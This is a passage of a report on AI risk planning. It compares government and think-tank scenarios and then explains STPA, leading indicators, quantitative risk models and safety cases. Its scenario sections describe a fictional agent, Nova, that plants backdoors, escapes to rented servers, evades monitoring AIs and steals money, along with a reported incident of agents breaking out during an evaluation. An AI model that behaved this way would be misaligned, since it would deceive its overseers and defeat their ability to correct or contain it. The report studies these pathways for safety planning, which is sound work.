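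The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios. It treated advanced AI as certain and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This let it examine the more advanced futures in depth, and it interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the scenarios were credible. But it left out Open Frontier, where frequent cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure. Hospitals would be an obvious target for these attacks, even though AI is less capable in that scenario.

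### The Nova incident

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could shape advanced AI and reduced them to nine. It gave each factor two values, such as a global safety agreement existing or not, which made 512 combinations. The team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest and based its scenarios on the groups.

Discarding some of the 512 combinations raised the share that include automated AI research from half to 80 per cent, before anyone had judged how likely such research is. The centre defines automated AI research as AI that can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. The team dropped combinations that had neither automated research nor a reliable way to align very capable AI with its developers' goals, reasoning that alignment matters less when AI is weaker. It also dropped arms races without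 automated research. Together, these rules removed 192 of the 256 combinations without automated research and none of the 256 with it, leaving 320.

The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did so because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because such futures are unlikely. When open models lead to disaster in these scenarios, that is partly because of this selection.

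The centre's "Diplomacy" scenario contains the clearest failure pathway in either set. It concerns Nova, an AI agent made by a fictional company called FrontierAI:

1. In training, Nova learns to pursue long-term goals and comes to treat company restrictions as obstacles.
2. While helping engineers improve the company's cybersecurity, it secretly inserts backdoors. The company shuts down that copy before it can use them.
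3. A US government body tests Nova and approves a staged release. To meet demand, FrontierAI runs copies on less secure computers owned by other companies.
4. A user keeps telling one copy to make money quickly by trading cryptocurrency. It finds a backdoor and copies itself to rented servers, where it has more freedom to pursue the goal.
5. The AI models that monitor Nova don't recognise what is happening. The escaped copies steal about $140,000 before researchers at a non-profit notice Nova's writing style in several scams.

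FrontierAI, the US military's cyber command and several cloud providers then shut the copies down. The Centre for Future Generations includes people, contractors, a government tester and a customer in the pathway, and most of them could have interrupted it by deciding differently. For example, FrontierAI could have reviewed Nova's security work more carefully or refused to use weaker servers.

The fourth step is the hardest to believe as written. Each session starts a new copy with no memory of earlier ones, so this copy had to rediscover a backdoor from a company project it knew nothing about, while running on another company's computer. The centre doesn't explain how it did this. Perhaps the new copy worked out where it would have put a backdoor, or perhaps the weaker servers let it search FrontierAI's systems. The first possibility would be a reason for independent review of any security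 code an AI writes, and the second would be a reason for a stronger barrier between the servers and the company's network. The centre also doesn't explain why human engineers missed the backdoors for months.

Later in the same future, another developer publicly calls for a halt because its filters detect only 95 per cent of attempts to bypass its newest model's safeguards. It fears that one successful attempt could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

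The centre's other futures help fill two gaps in the British set. One ending of its "Plateau" scenario resembles Open Frontier but gives a reason why defence falls behind. A research group breaks an open model's protections, the developer urges everyone to strengthen their cybersecurity, and few take the warning seriously. Small companies and local governments suffer most because they have the weakest defences.

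The centre's own "Take-off" scenario includes an extremely capable model with published weights, a combination that the British revision removed. Terrorists use a version without safeguards to plan a biological attack, and they find a laboratory that does not screen its orders for dangerous genetic material. Intelligence agencies only just contain the outbreak. The pathway requires both the model and the laboratory's failure to screen orders.

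### Trajectories, forecasts and games

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published in February 2026, describes four possible courses for AI progress, from stalled to accelerated. It draws on experts' views and the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability. These trajectories help a planner decide which capabilities to prepare for, but they are only the start of a failure pathway. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but very different levels of harm. To extend a trajectory to a loss, an analyst would have to add who uses the AI, what they let it do and who could stop it.

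*AI 2027*, by the research group AI Futures Project, is a forecast told as a story. It follows one detailed course of events, then divides into two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, wrote an earlier story of this kind in 2021, about the years up to 2026. Readers can check a forecast with dates event by event, but they can't check the five British scenarios that way because the Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of several.

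A policy designed for a single story may fail in every other future. A planner can use the story as one more test of a policy, but accurate predictions about the early years would not show that either ending is likely.

In all these works, the authors decide what governments and companies do. After the Nova incident, for example, the US president asks American companies to pause further releases. In the role-play exercise *Intelligence Rising*, players acting as governments and AI companies make such choices themselves as the technology advances. Someone playing the president might refuse to pause if another player seemed about to overtake the country.

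If truces between players keep collapsing, planners have reason to ask what a real truce would need to last. But they can't infer from the games how often real leaders would break one. Players face no real consequences for racing, and the rules determine how much a lead is worth and how likely an accident is. Some players may also have read stories about AI races and act them out. Playing more games reduces the influence of any one unusual group, but every group still plays by the same rules. Organisers could test how much the rules affect the results by changing them in half the games, for instance by letting players verify one another's promises.

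### Do the exercises agree independently?

Four pathways appear in both the British and the European scenarios.

| Pathway | Government Office for Science | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers remove an open model's safeguards and defenders fall behind | Open Frontier | Plateau and Take-off |
| AI hides its goals while a race weakens oversight | Take-Off | Take-off |
| Rival states automate military decisions and lose time to correct mistakes | Take-Off | Arms race |
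| A few companies gain control over technology that other countries depend on | Transformation Economy | Big AI |

The two groups were not separate, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the pathways are worth studying than it would be if they had been. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and Hamish Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, advised on both sets of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations took early ideas from Kokotajlo's 2021 story, received informal feedback from the *AI 2027* project and cited the first British scenarios to support its method. Its advisers also included three people from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank that ran a national security scenario exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025.

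The European scenarios and the new British ones share phrases and details. In both, safety research succeeds but leaves the problem of how to "enforce these techniques globally" and prevent the spread of dangerous systems. Both also describe AI companies paying people to record their screens as training material. The European scenarios were finished in April 2025, more than a year before the British ones appeared, so the British team may have drawn on them, or both teams may have used a third source.

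The reports are also linked through reference works. The OECD's paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British office cites, and the European team used an earlier edition. This overlap isn't improper, since experts in a small field read one another's work, and they may all be right. But a pathway that appears in four reports with common advisers and sources has much less support than one that four teams find independently.

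Differences between the sets can therefore be more useful than their agreement. The British team removed a highly capable open model from its set, while the European team made one central to a near-disaster. Planners should ask which assumption led to this difference. In the British scenario, developers stop publishing weights to protect their lead and prevent misuse, whereas in the European one, a Chinese company publishes them because it fears American dominance more. Both motives are believable, and a policy should work under either.

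### The scenarios and the events of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month after the British scenarios appeared, and 15 months after the Centre for Future Generations finalised the content of its own. The centre had anticipated much of the incident. In its scenarios, agents learn to trick the software that grades them, Nova leaves its developer's control while pursuing an assigned task, and outsiders notice before the company does. Nova escapes in late 2027, more than a year after the similar incident at Hugging Face.

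The Government Office for Science had also described AI systems that escape their operators, coordinate many copies and avoid shutdown. It placed them in Open Frontier, a scenario in which open-weight models are widespread. The real agents, by contrast, were a leading closed developer's models, running in its own evaluation.

Neither set of scenarios includes an escape that begins in a safety test. The government's tests in the Nova story are a safeguard that proves too weak, but in July 2026 the test itself created the danger. A planner who treats testing only as protection has no reason to consider how a test could harm other companies.

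The breach also casts doubt on the European team's rule that alignment matters less without automated AI research, because agents ignored the limits of an assignment and attacked another company without first taking over AI research. According to the British report, developers in mid-2026 were using AI to speed up key parts of their research, but full automation would probably need further advances. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the total speed-up had reached the centre's threshold of three times.

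Some of the centre's other expectations now look doubtful. In Plateau, progress has levelled off further by late 2026, but the British office found dramatic advances in its June 2026 review. In Big AI, Chinese developers are more than a year behind by early 2027 and the US government moves to restrict open models. The British report, however, describes China as the leader in open-weight models and notes that American policy encourages their release. Both futures are still useful for testing a plan, since progress could slow and policy could change, but a company using them now should update the starting point.

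The scenarios also include few ordinary mistakes. Their escaped systems plant backdoors, deceive experts and defeat monitors. The real incidents happened in large part because an internet connection was left open at Anthropic and OpenAI staff let a run continue after a warning. The closest example in either set of scenarios is FrontierAI's decision to run Nova on another company's less secure computers.

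## How can planning scenarios and STPA be used together?

Planning scenarios often leave gaps, such as the unexplained discovery of a backdoor in the Nova story, because their writers start from large changes in the world and rarely trace them to a particular command or piece of feedback. An STPA team works at that level of detail, but it analyzes a system with a particular staff, budget and set of rules, and the analysis may no longer hold when these change.

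Every STPA depends on assumptions, for example that a company will have enough people to check its agents' code. A planning scenario gives the team a reason to ask whether those assumptions will still be true in three years. The main published work on this link between the methods covers leading indicators, which planners use to monitor such assumptions. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) explains how to derive these indicators from a hazard analysis.

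### How Bhopal became dangerous

In 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic methyl isocyanate that killed thousands of people. Leveson points out that almost all the factors that contributed to the disaster were in place before the event that triggered it. The plant was losing money, and Union Carbide had ordered cuts without considering how they might affect safety.

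| What safety depended on | What had happened by 1984 |
|---|---|
| A refrigeration unit keeps the chemical cool | The plant had switched it off, probably to save money |
| An alarm gives early warning of rising temperature | Staff had raised its threshold when the refrigeration stopped |
| Tanks are never more than half full | Staff did not follow the rule |
| A flare tower and a scrubber deal with escaping gas | An audit had found many safety devices broken or inadequate |
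| Someone fills every critical job on each shift | Jobs stayed empty when workers called in sick |

The first two changes were worse together than either was alone. Without refrigeration the tanks were warmer, so the alarm would presumably have kept going off at the old threshold. Raising the threshold stopped the nuisance alarms but also removed the early warning.

Union Carbide had evidence of the danger. Two years before the disaster, the audit had recorded most of the problems that led to it, including leaking valves and bad gauges, but the company did not make sure anyone corrected them. A similar accident at the plant in 1983 had killed one person.

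The shortage of money was a common cause of most of the changes, similar to the correlated drift that the FRAM analysis found in AI developers' safeguards. But hindsight makes the signs at Bhopal look clearer than they were. Many plants cut maintenance and never have a disaster, and one case can't show how often the same signs would be a false alarm.

### RAND's assumption-based planning

Leveson took the idea of monitoring assumptions, and several of her terms, from the research institute RAND. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army, which was planning up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends to predict the most likely future. This works badly in uncertain times, when no single future is very likely.

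RAND's method has five steps. Planners list the important assumptions behind an existing plan and pick out those that could fail during the period it covers. They choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming more or less secure. They then define shaping actions, usually to keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, to prepare for its failure. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the difference using the example of a dinner date. Repairing an unreliable car before driving to the restaurant is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow his car is a hedging action.

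Shell used a similar approach when considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas would stay expensive. The price could fall if relations with the Soviet Union improved and European countries dropped their informal agreement to limit the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets to 35 per cent. According to Dewar and colleagues, Shell's planners identified Mikhail Gorbachev as a possible leader of such a change and watched for it. As a hedge, the company worked harder to reduce the platform's cost.

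Most scenario planners start with changes in the outside world and ask how they would affect a plan. RAND's planners start with the plan, pick one of its assumptions, and describe a plausible future in which it has failed. Dewar argues that such scenarios are relevant by design, whereas consultants often write detailed ones that an organisation can't easily relate to its own decisions.

However, planners can break only the assumptions they have noticed. To widen the search for possible changes, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years and having to guess the Army's role. Before answering, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. One question was whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, which suggested a future in which the United Nations had taken over as policeman.

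Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. This is a low standard because planners may like a method that doesn't improve their plans. Even a correct finding can come too late. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose head of planning agreed in late 2000 that the company's plans seemed to depend on a continuing boom. The market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn.

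### Finding the assumptions in a hazard analysis

Leveson applies the idea to TCAS, a device that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision is possible. One assumption in its requirements is that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, for 20 years after 1990. Many of the device's calculations depend on this figure, so someone has to monitor the traffic and have the calculations redone if it gets denser.

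Other assumptions come from the remedies for loss scenarios. TCAS could distract pilots with instructions during take-off, so the designers added a mode that displays traffic without giving instructions. They assumed that pilots would use this mode only during take-off or when landing on parallel runways. A pilot who leaves it on will get no instruction to climb or descend when one is needed, so the remedy creates a new way for a collision to happen. Leveson and Thomas suggest that airlines could use recorded flight data to check some assumptions about pilots' behaviour automatically.

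The control structure contains assumptions too. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The designers of TCAS knew that its instructions might conflict with those of an air traffic controller on the ground. They assumed that pilots would then obey TCAS and that airlines would train them to do so. The airline involved had not given this training for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking. The control centre should also have had two controllers on duty, but for a while it had been leaving one alone at night. A check on either assumption could have revealed before the collision that the controls were weakening.

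Leveson uses RAND's term "signpost" differently. For Dewar, a signpost is a sign that an assumption "is broken or dangerously weak", which Leveson calls a leading indicator. She uses "signpost" for a foreseeable change, such as new construction at a plant, that should trigger a planned response.

For each leading indicator, a company should record the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if the assumption fails. Leveson recommends choosing the response in advance and perhaps giving the monitoring to an independent organisation rather than to the project's managers.

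General statistics are a poor substitute for indicators chosen in this way. NASA collected 600 measurements a month on its space shuttle programme before the loss of Columbia, and none helped to predict it. Leveson also reports a trial at a drinking water plant, where Ioannis Dokas and colleagues used an extended version of STPA to look for warning signs. They identified 43, and the staff already used only six of them. The plant added 14 to its safety management system. The staff evidently found these signs relevant, but the trial doesn't show that any of them would appear before an accident.

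### Possible failures and likely ones

A company can't check every assumption all the time. When the list gets too long, Dewar and colleagues reluctantly shorten it using each assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failure. Leveson asks only whether assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that they could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and then prioritizes the ones linked to the most severe hazards.

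Leveson's main reason is that estimates of likelihood are often badly wrong. Engineers assumed that lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787 would malfunction once in 10 million flight hours. They malfunctioned twice in the first 52,000, almost 400 times the expected rate. She says she has helped investigate many accidents caused by hazards that engineers had dismissed as not credible. Engineers often make this judgement before analysing how a hazard could arise, when they know least about it.

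RAND's experience supports her. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. This assumption could have failed in several ways, and the one that happened, the disappearance of the Soviet threat, did not seem the most plausible. A planner who kept only the likely ways might have left it out.

Vulnerability overlaps with likelihood, however. Leveson says an assumption deserves consideration unless its chance of failing is zero, yet she would ignore the risk of a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is tiny but not zero. She concedes that plausibility could be seen as a proxy for likelihood, but replies that people make fewer errors when they choose between "possible" and "impossible" than when they estimate a probability such as 3.5 in 10 million. With a new technology such as AI, so much is possible that this test will rule out few assumptions, and analysts will have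 to sort the rest mainly by severity.

Leveson argues that a long list of risks is manageable because good design can deal with most of them. An early version of her approach identified 250 risks for the independent safety authority that NASA set up after the Columbia accident, but most did not need continual monitoring.

### A procedure that joins the two

Researchers have already used STPA to generate test scenarios, which are different from planning scenarios. For example, Wallner, Gran and colleagues propose using it to choose which situations to simulate when testing the safety of autonomous ships. The procedure below combines STPA with planning scenarios. Its parts are published, but the combination is a suggestion with no track record.

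| Step | What the team does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out an STPA of the present system | Leveson and Thomas |
| 2 | Lists the assumptions behind the control structure, the UCAs and the remedies | Leveson |
| 3 | Goes through the control structure once for each planning scenario and marks the assumptions that fail | Suggestion |
| 4 | Redraws the control structure where necessary, then looks again for UCAs and loss scenarios | Suggestion, based on the usual practice of repeating an analysis after a change |
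| 5 | Takes each important assumption that no scenario has broken and writes a scenario in which it fails | Dewar and colleagues |
| 6 | Chooses shaping actions, hedging actions and leading indicators | Leveson |
| 7 | Checks that each indicator would give enough warning in every scenario | Suggestion, using a rule about lead times from Dewar and colleagues |

The team can examine several failed assumptions together by working through whole scenarios. RAND's planners normally consider failed assumptions one at a time, because even ten assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations. This shortcut is risky in safety work because safeguards can fail together. At Bhopal, the plant lacked refrigeration, an early alarm and reliable gas treatment at the same time. A planning scenario about budget cuts, like the one imagined for Texas City, would have included all three failures.

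Four planning scenarios cover only a few of the possible combinations, and their writers decide which ones. The team therefore also has to test what happens if the assumptions that held in all four are false. The new British scenarios, for instance, leave out a highly capable open-weight model. If a company's safeguards assume that attackers don't have one, the team should write a scenario in which they do.

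Repeating the search for unsafe control actions (UCAs) takes the most work. The team can limit this work by starting with the control actions that depend on a failed assumption, but it will then miss any dependence that nobody wrote down.

### An illustration: when to hire more reviewers

In this invented example, a company's AI agents write 50 software changes a day, and its reviewers can check 200. One safety constraint is that a person must check every change before it reaches customers, so the analysis assumes that the reviewers will have enough time. The team considers four planning scenarios.

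| Planning scenario | Assumption that fails | What the team adds to the STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The number of changes doubles every 4 months | Reviewers have time to read every change | A UCA: a reviewer approves a security repair too late, when attackers are already exploiting the flaw |
| The number doubles every 12 months | The same assumption, but later | The same UCA |
| A new model writes changes that take twice as long to check | Reviewers can check 200 changes a day | A loss scenario: reviewers skim the changes to keep up and approve harmful code |
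| After a budget cut, an AI reviewer replaces half the staff | A person checks every change | A new controller, with its own process model, feedback and UCAs |

The first STPA would already have listed approving harmful code as a UCA. But the team could easily have overlooked the UCA of approving a repair too late, because there is no queue while reviewers have three-quarters of their time free.

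The company also has to decide when to hire more reviewers. The number of changes must double twice to rise from 50 a day to the reviewers' limit of 200, which takes 8 months in the fast scenario and 24 in the slow one. Managers propose an alarm at 100 changes a day, half the limit. It would give them 12 months' warning in the slow scenario but only 4 in the fast one. If hiring and training take 6 months, the new reviewers would start 2 months too late in the fast scenario. By then, the agents would be producing about 280 changes a day, and more than 1,600 would be waiting for review.

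The highest safe alarm level is C/2^(L/T), where C is the reviewers' capacity, L is the time needed to add more capacity, and T is the doubling time. In the fast scenario, this is 200/2^1.5, or about 71.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reach their limit | After 8 months | After 24 months |
| Warning from an alarm at 100 a day | 4 months | 12 months |
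| Warning from an alarm at 70 a day | 6 months | 18 months |
| Highest alarm level that gives 6 months' warning | 71 a day | 141 a day |

An alarm at 70 works in both scenarios, but in the slow one the new reviewers would be ready a year before anyone needed them. The company could try to avoid this by watching the pace of growth. The number of changes takes about two months to rise from 50 to 70 in the fast scenario and about six in the slow one. But growth can speed up later. If the number rose slowly to 100 and then began to double every four months, only four months would remain before the new reviewers were needed.

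Dewar and colleagues suggest another approach, in which planners ask how soon an assumption could fail, whether they would see the failure coming and how long their response would take. They can wait if the warning would come early enough, or if they could respond quickly once the assumption had failed. The company can't hire quickly, but it could prepare a daily limit on the agents' output that managers can impose overnight. With this hedge, it could safely delay hiring until the reviewers were nearly at capacity, if managers were willing to limit the agents' output for months while the new staff trained.

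The third planning scenario shows a weakness in the alarm. If each change takes twice as long to check, the reviewers' limit falls to 100 a day. With fast growth, the alarm should then have sounded at about 35 changes a day, and the agents are already producing 50. Counting changes doesn't reveal this, so the company also needs to track how long reviewers spend on each one. The average time can mislead too, because reviewers who skim will appear to be getting faster. Planting a few known errors and counting how many the reviewers find would help reveal skimming.

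The company's record for the first indicator could specify a weekly count and a decision to start hiring at 70 changes a day. With a monthly count, the threshold would have to be about 60, because the number might pass 70 just after one count and go unnoticed until the next. The record should also state who may change the threshold. In the fast scenario, the alarm sounds after two months, when the reviewers still have almost two-thirds of their time free, so a manager might well decide that it is too sensitive and raise the threshold to 100. The staff at Bhopal similarly raised the threshold of their temperature alarm.

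## What can a developer or regulator decide from the results?

After an STPA of its coding agents, a developer still has to decide whether to release the next model, and a regulator may have to judge the developer's reasons. If the analysis identifies an unsafe control action (UCA) in which the safety team stops an agent too late, the resulting requirement is that the team must be able to stop an agent while its changes can still be undone. The analysis also shows that someone on every shift needs the authority to do this, and that the developer should find out how long past warnings took to arrive. Planning scenarios add conditions under which the requirement might become too weak, such as agents that work twice as fast.

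Neither method gives the probability that a late stop will cause serious harm next year, or shows whether a late stop is a bigger problem than an unmaintained list of permitted commands. Leveson and the people who build quantitative models of AI risk disagree about whether developers should try to answer these questions with probabilities.

### The Boeing 787 battery

Leveson argues against likelihood estimates using the example of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, which failed far more often than engineers had assumed. Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent, or release hot gas, about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). On 7 January 2013, one of the two large batteries in a 787 parked in Boston caught fire. Nine days later, a 787 in Japan made an emergency landing after a similar battery failure.

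If the estimated rate were correct, the chance of two or more events in the fleet's first 52,000 hours would be about one in 74,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in less than 250,000 flight hours, a rate still at least 120 times the estimate.

The estimate came from about 14,000 similar cells that the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had sold for industrial use, none of which had failed. If nothing fails in N hours, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/N. By that rule, 14,000 cells running continuously for two years would have been enough to support Boeing's figure for an eight-cell battery. But none of those cells had flown, and a larger sample of industrial cells would not have corrected this. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two sets of cells were used, even though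 only the aircraft's cells were exposed to changes in altitude.

Leveson adds that different groups have calculated very different accident frequencies for the same system. She also lists disasters, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in systems whose calculated accident probability was one in a billion or less. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out systems with equally low estimates that never had an accident. Her stronger evidence is several aircraft accidents in which engineers had relied on such an estimate to decide that a specific protection was unnecessary.

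She also argues that many errors aren't random, so a probability can't describe them. The software in the earlier illustration braked late every time the car met a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. But engineers could still measure how often cars meet such obstacles at that speed, so a probability can describe the circumstances even when the software's response to them never varies.

### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted cybercrime

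*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of a model's capabilities don't show how much harm the model would cause. Without an estimate of harm, a developer can't tell whether a safeguard is proportionate, and a regulator can't enforce a limit on risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes six steps for producing such estimates. The figures in the last column are invented.

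| Step | What the modellers do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose representative combinations of attacker, target and method | Criminal gangs use ransomware against medium-sized companies |
| 2 | Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate | Number of gangs, attempts per gang, chance of success at each of four stages, damage per success |
| 3 | Estimate the risk without AI | 100 gangs × 10 attempts × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2) × $2 million = $40 million a year |
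| 4 | Choose a measure of AI capability | Score on a set of hacking tasks |
| 5 | Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score | Attempts rise to 15 per gang, and the chance of success at the last stage rises from 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 6 | Combine the estimates | 100 × 15 × 0.04 × $2 million = $120 million a year |

In the illustration, AI adds $80 million a year to the damage. A safeguard that brought the last stage back to 0.2 would save $60 million, which the developer could compare with the safeguard's cost. An STPA might lead to the same safeguard but would not estimate the savings. A numerical prediction is also easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and reported losses don't change, its builders have to explain why. Someone who predicted a "significant" rise could claim that almost any outcome fit the prediction.

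Murray and colleagues use ranges instead of single figures like those in the table. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. The modellers then fit a probability distribution to each revised answer. In a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws one value for every quantity from these distributions and calculates the total damage. The modellers use the resulting range of totals to estimate the chance that the damage will exceed a given sum.

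Each draw uses only one expert's answers, because an expert who underestimates one quantity may well underestimate the others. If all seven quantities in the illustration were 50 per cent higher than estimated, the damage would be about 17 times the estimate (1.5⁷). Mixing experts' answers in one draw would make such a combination look rarer than it is.

The range reflects experts' uncertainty about average values but not how much real outcomes vary, so it probably understates the risk of rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those losses separately. They also assume, for simplicity, that no attack succeeds by a route outside the model, so an interaction failure that nobody has listed adds nothing to the total.

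Good estimates also take time, and one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and cybercrime. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs, Murray and colleagues falsified three of 12 probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch large errors, but only one reviewer was tested. They also used a language model to play five experts. Its estimates from two similar sets of hacking tasks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, so the simulated experts were consistent, though their estimates could still have been wrong. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), researchers have done little to establish when expert estimates are suitable for frontier AI and what their limits are.

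### Where each argument holds

Ransomware suits the quantitative method because attacks are frequent and investigators have recorded many of them. Loss of control is much harder to quantify because there is no accepted way to divide it into measurable steps, no catastrophic case to count, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave. Carlucci and colleagues considered the quantitative method for their study of internal agents and rejected it. Murray and colleagues believe their method will extend to loss of control but have tested it in depth only on cybercrime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists detailed threat modelling and estimates of uncertainty among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

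Developers can count smaller incidents, such as Anthropic's six problem runs out of 141,006, but that rate describes particular models in misconfigured tests. Applying it to agents that write code for customers would repeat Boeing's mistake with the industrial cells, which was to use a failure record from one use to predict failures in another.

Leveson's argument against probability estimates is strongest when someone wants to use a low estimate to drop a hazard from the analysis, especially for a new technology. If the estimate is wrong, everyone stops paying attention to a hazard that should have stayed in. Estimates are most defensible when a developer is choosing between safeguards for a hazard already on the list, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two may still identify the better safeguard.

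The NTSB wanted aircraft makers to justify the data behind their probabilities and to be more cautious where data were scarce. Boeing's redesign shows one way to be cautious. The company tried to make cell failures less likely, but it also put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside, which protects the aircraft however often the cells vent. Similarly, an AI developer could run its hacking tests on machines with no physical connection to the internet, so it wouldn't have to estimate how often an agent would misuse a connection.

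### Choosing what to fix first

Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their hazards and unsafe control actions (UCAs) because they feared that, with so little public data, scores would give a "false impression of quantitative grounding". They left the ranking to developers, who have incident histories and know how much work their monitors and reviewers handle.

Leaving the findings unranked was reasonable for outsiders with no budget. A developer has to rank them, because funding one repair before another ranks them. Severity alone isn't enough to set the order, since STPA assumes worst-case conditions and can link many different unsafe control actions to the same severe loss. The developer can also ask whether another control would catch the problem, whether staff could undo the harm and how much work the repair needs. The table applies these questions to four of the study's findings, with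 invented answers.

| Finding | Would another control catch it? | Could staff undo the harm? | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety team stops an agent too late | No | Not after the code has spread | Several weeks |
| The monitor has not been adjusted to a new model | Sometimes, when people check samples | Usually | Several weeks |
| Nobody maintains the list of permitted commands | Sometimes, at code review | Usually | One day |
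| Reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code | Sometimes, in automatic tests | Usually | One day |

The company should make the two one-day repairs immediately, then work on the late stop, and then on the monitor. This ranking still contains hidden judgements about likelihood, because "sometimes" could mean nine times in ten or one in ten. Tests with planted errors would make the ranking more precise.

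A developer can often choose between two repairs without estimating the probability of the loss each one prevents. Suppose the repairs cost the same, and one prevents a £5 million loss while the other prevents a £200,000 loss. The first is the better choice unless the smaller loss is more than 25 times as likely as the larger one. People who could not agree on either probability may still agree that the ratio is well below 25.

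### From an STPA to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Murray and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their research and governance frameworks. An STPA can supply much of the structure of this argument, as this invented example shows.

| Part of the safety case | Example |
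|---|---|
| Claim | Staff can stop any internal coding agent before its changes become permanent |
| Hazard and UCA behind the claim | The agent works faster than people can intervene; the safety team stops it too late |
| Requirement | The agent must stop within ten minutes of a warning |
| Evidence | In 300 unannounced drills, the agent stopped in time every time |
| Conditions | The agents work no faster than they do now, and the safety team keeps its present staff |

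None of the 300 drills failed, so by the 3/N rule the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar warnings would lead to a late stop. The drills begin with a warning, so they can't show whether the monitor would give one, and a claim that it would needs its own evidence. The developer can use the conditions to decide when to repeat the drills, and leading indicators to see when a condition is about to fail.

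A safety case with many claims needs very strong evidence for each. If a developer is 95 per cent confident that it has controlled each of eight hazards, and the eight judgements are independent, it can be only about 66 per cent confident that it has controlled all eight. If the claims share a weakness, for example because they all rely on the same monitor, the judgements are not independent and the 66 per cent figure is unreliable.

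A reviewer can trace every requirement back to a loss and still not know whether the list of hazards is complete. In an orderly safety assessment of its battery, for example, Boeing identified overcharging as the only known way for a cell to vent with fire, and required the chance of an overcharge to be below one in a billion flight hours.

Boeing had also considered a short circuit inside a cell, but assumed that only that cell would vent and that there would be no fire. It based this largely on a 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell and the cells beside it grew hotter but did not vent. The test used an early version of the battery, below its maximum operating temperature and without the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft. In Boston, one cell short-circuited and the failure spread to the other seven. Boeing had ruled this out, so its assessment included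 no requirement to contain it.

An STPA can have the same kind of gap. The study of internal agents, for example, left out communication between agents. Carlucci and colleagues also expect that other analysts would find different hazards from the same sources. In a safety case, the developer should therefore claim to control only the hazards that the analysis found, and describe how it searched for others. The safety case would be more convincing if a second team had analysed the system without seeing the first team's results and found few new hazards.

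### What developers' own frameworks cover

In *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries, including STPA and scenario analysis. They wrote for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They considered learning from other industries an obvious step for these companies, but not enough for catastrophic risks.

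Most of the safety frameworks that developers have published since then instead set thresholds for a model's capabilities, describe tests for them and assign safeguards to each threshold. Some do begin with a route to harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework derives its thresholds from the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it meets five criteria, including a plausible causal pathway to severe harm and a way to measure the capability involved. Neither commits its developer to carrying out an STPA or a similar analysis of the control structure.

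Thresholds of this kind can miss hazards that have little to do with capability. For example, testing a model would not reveal that nobody maintains its list of permitted commands. The thresholds can also be vague. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in someone's ability to make a biological weapon, which identifies a real concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

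### What the law requires

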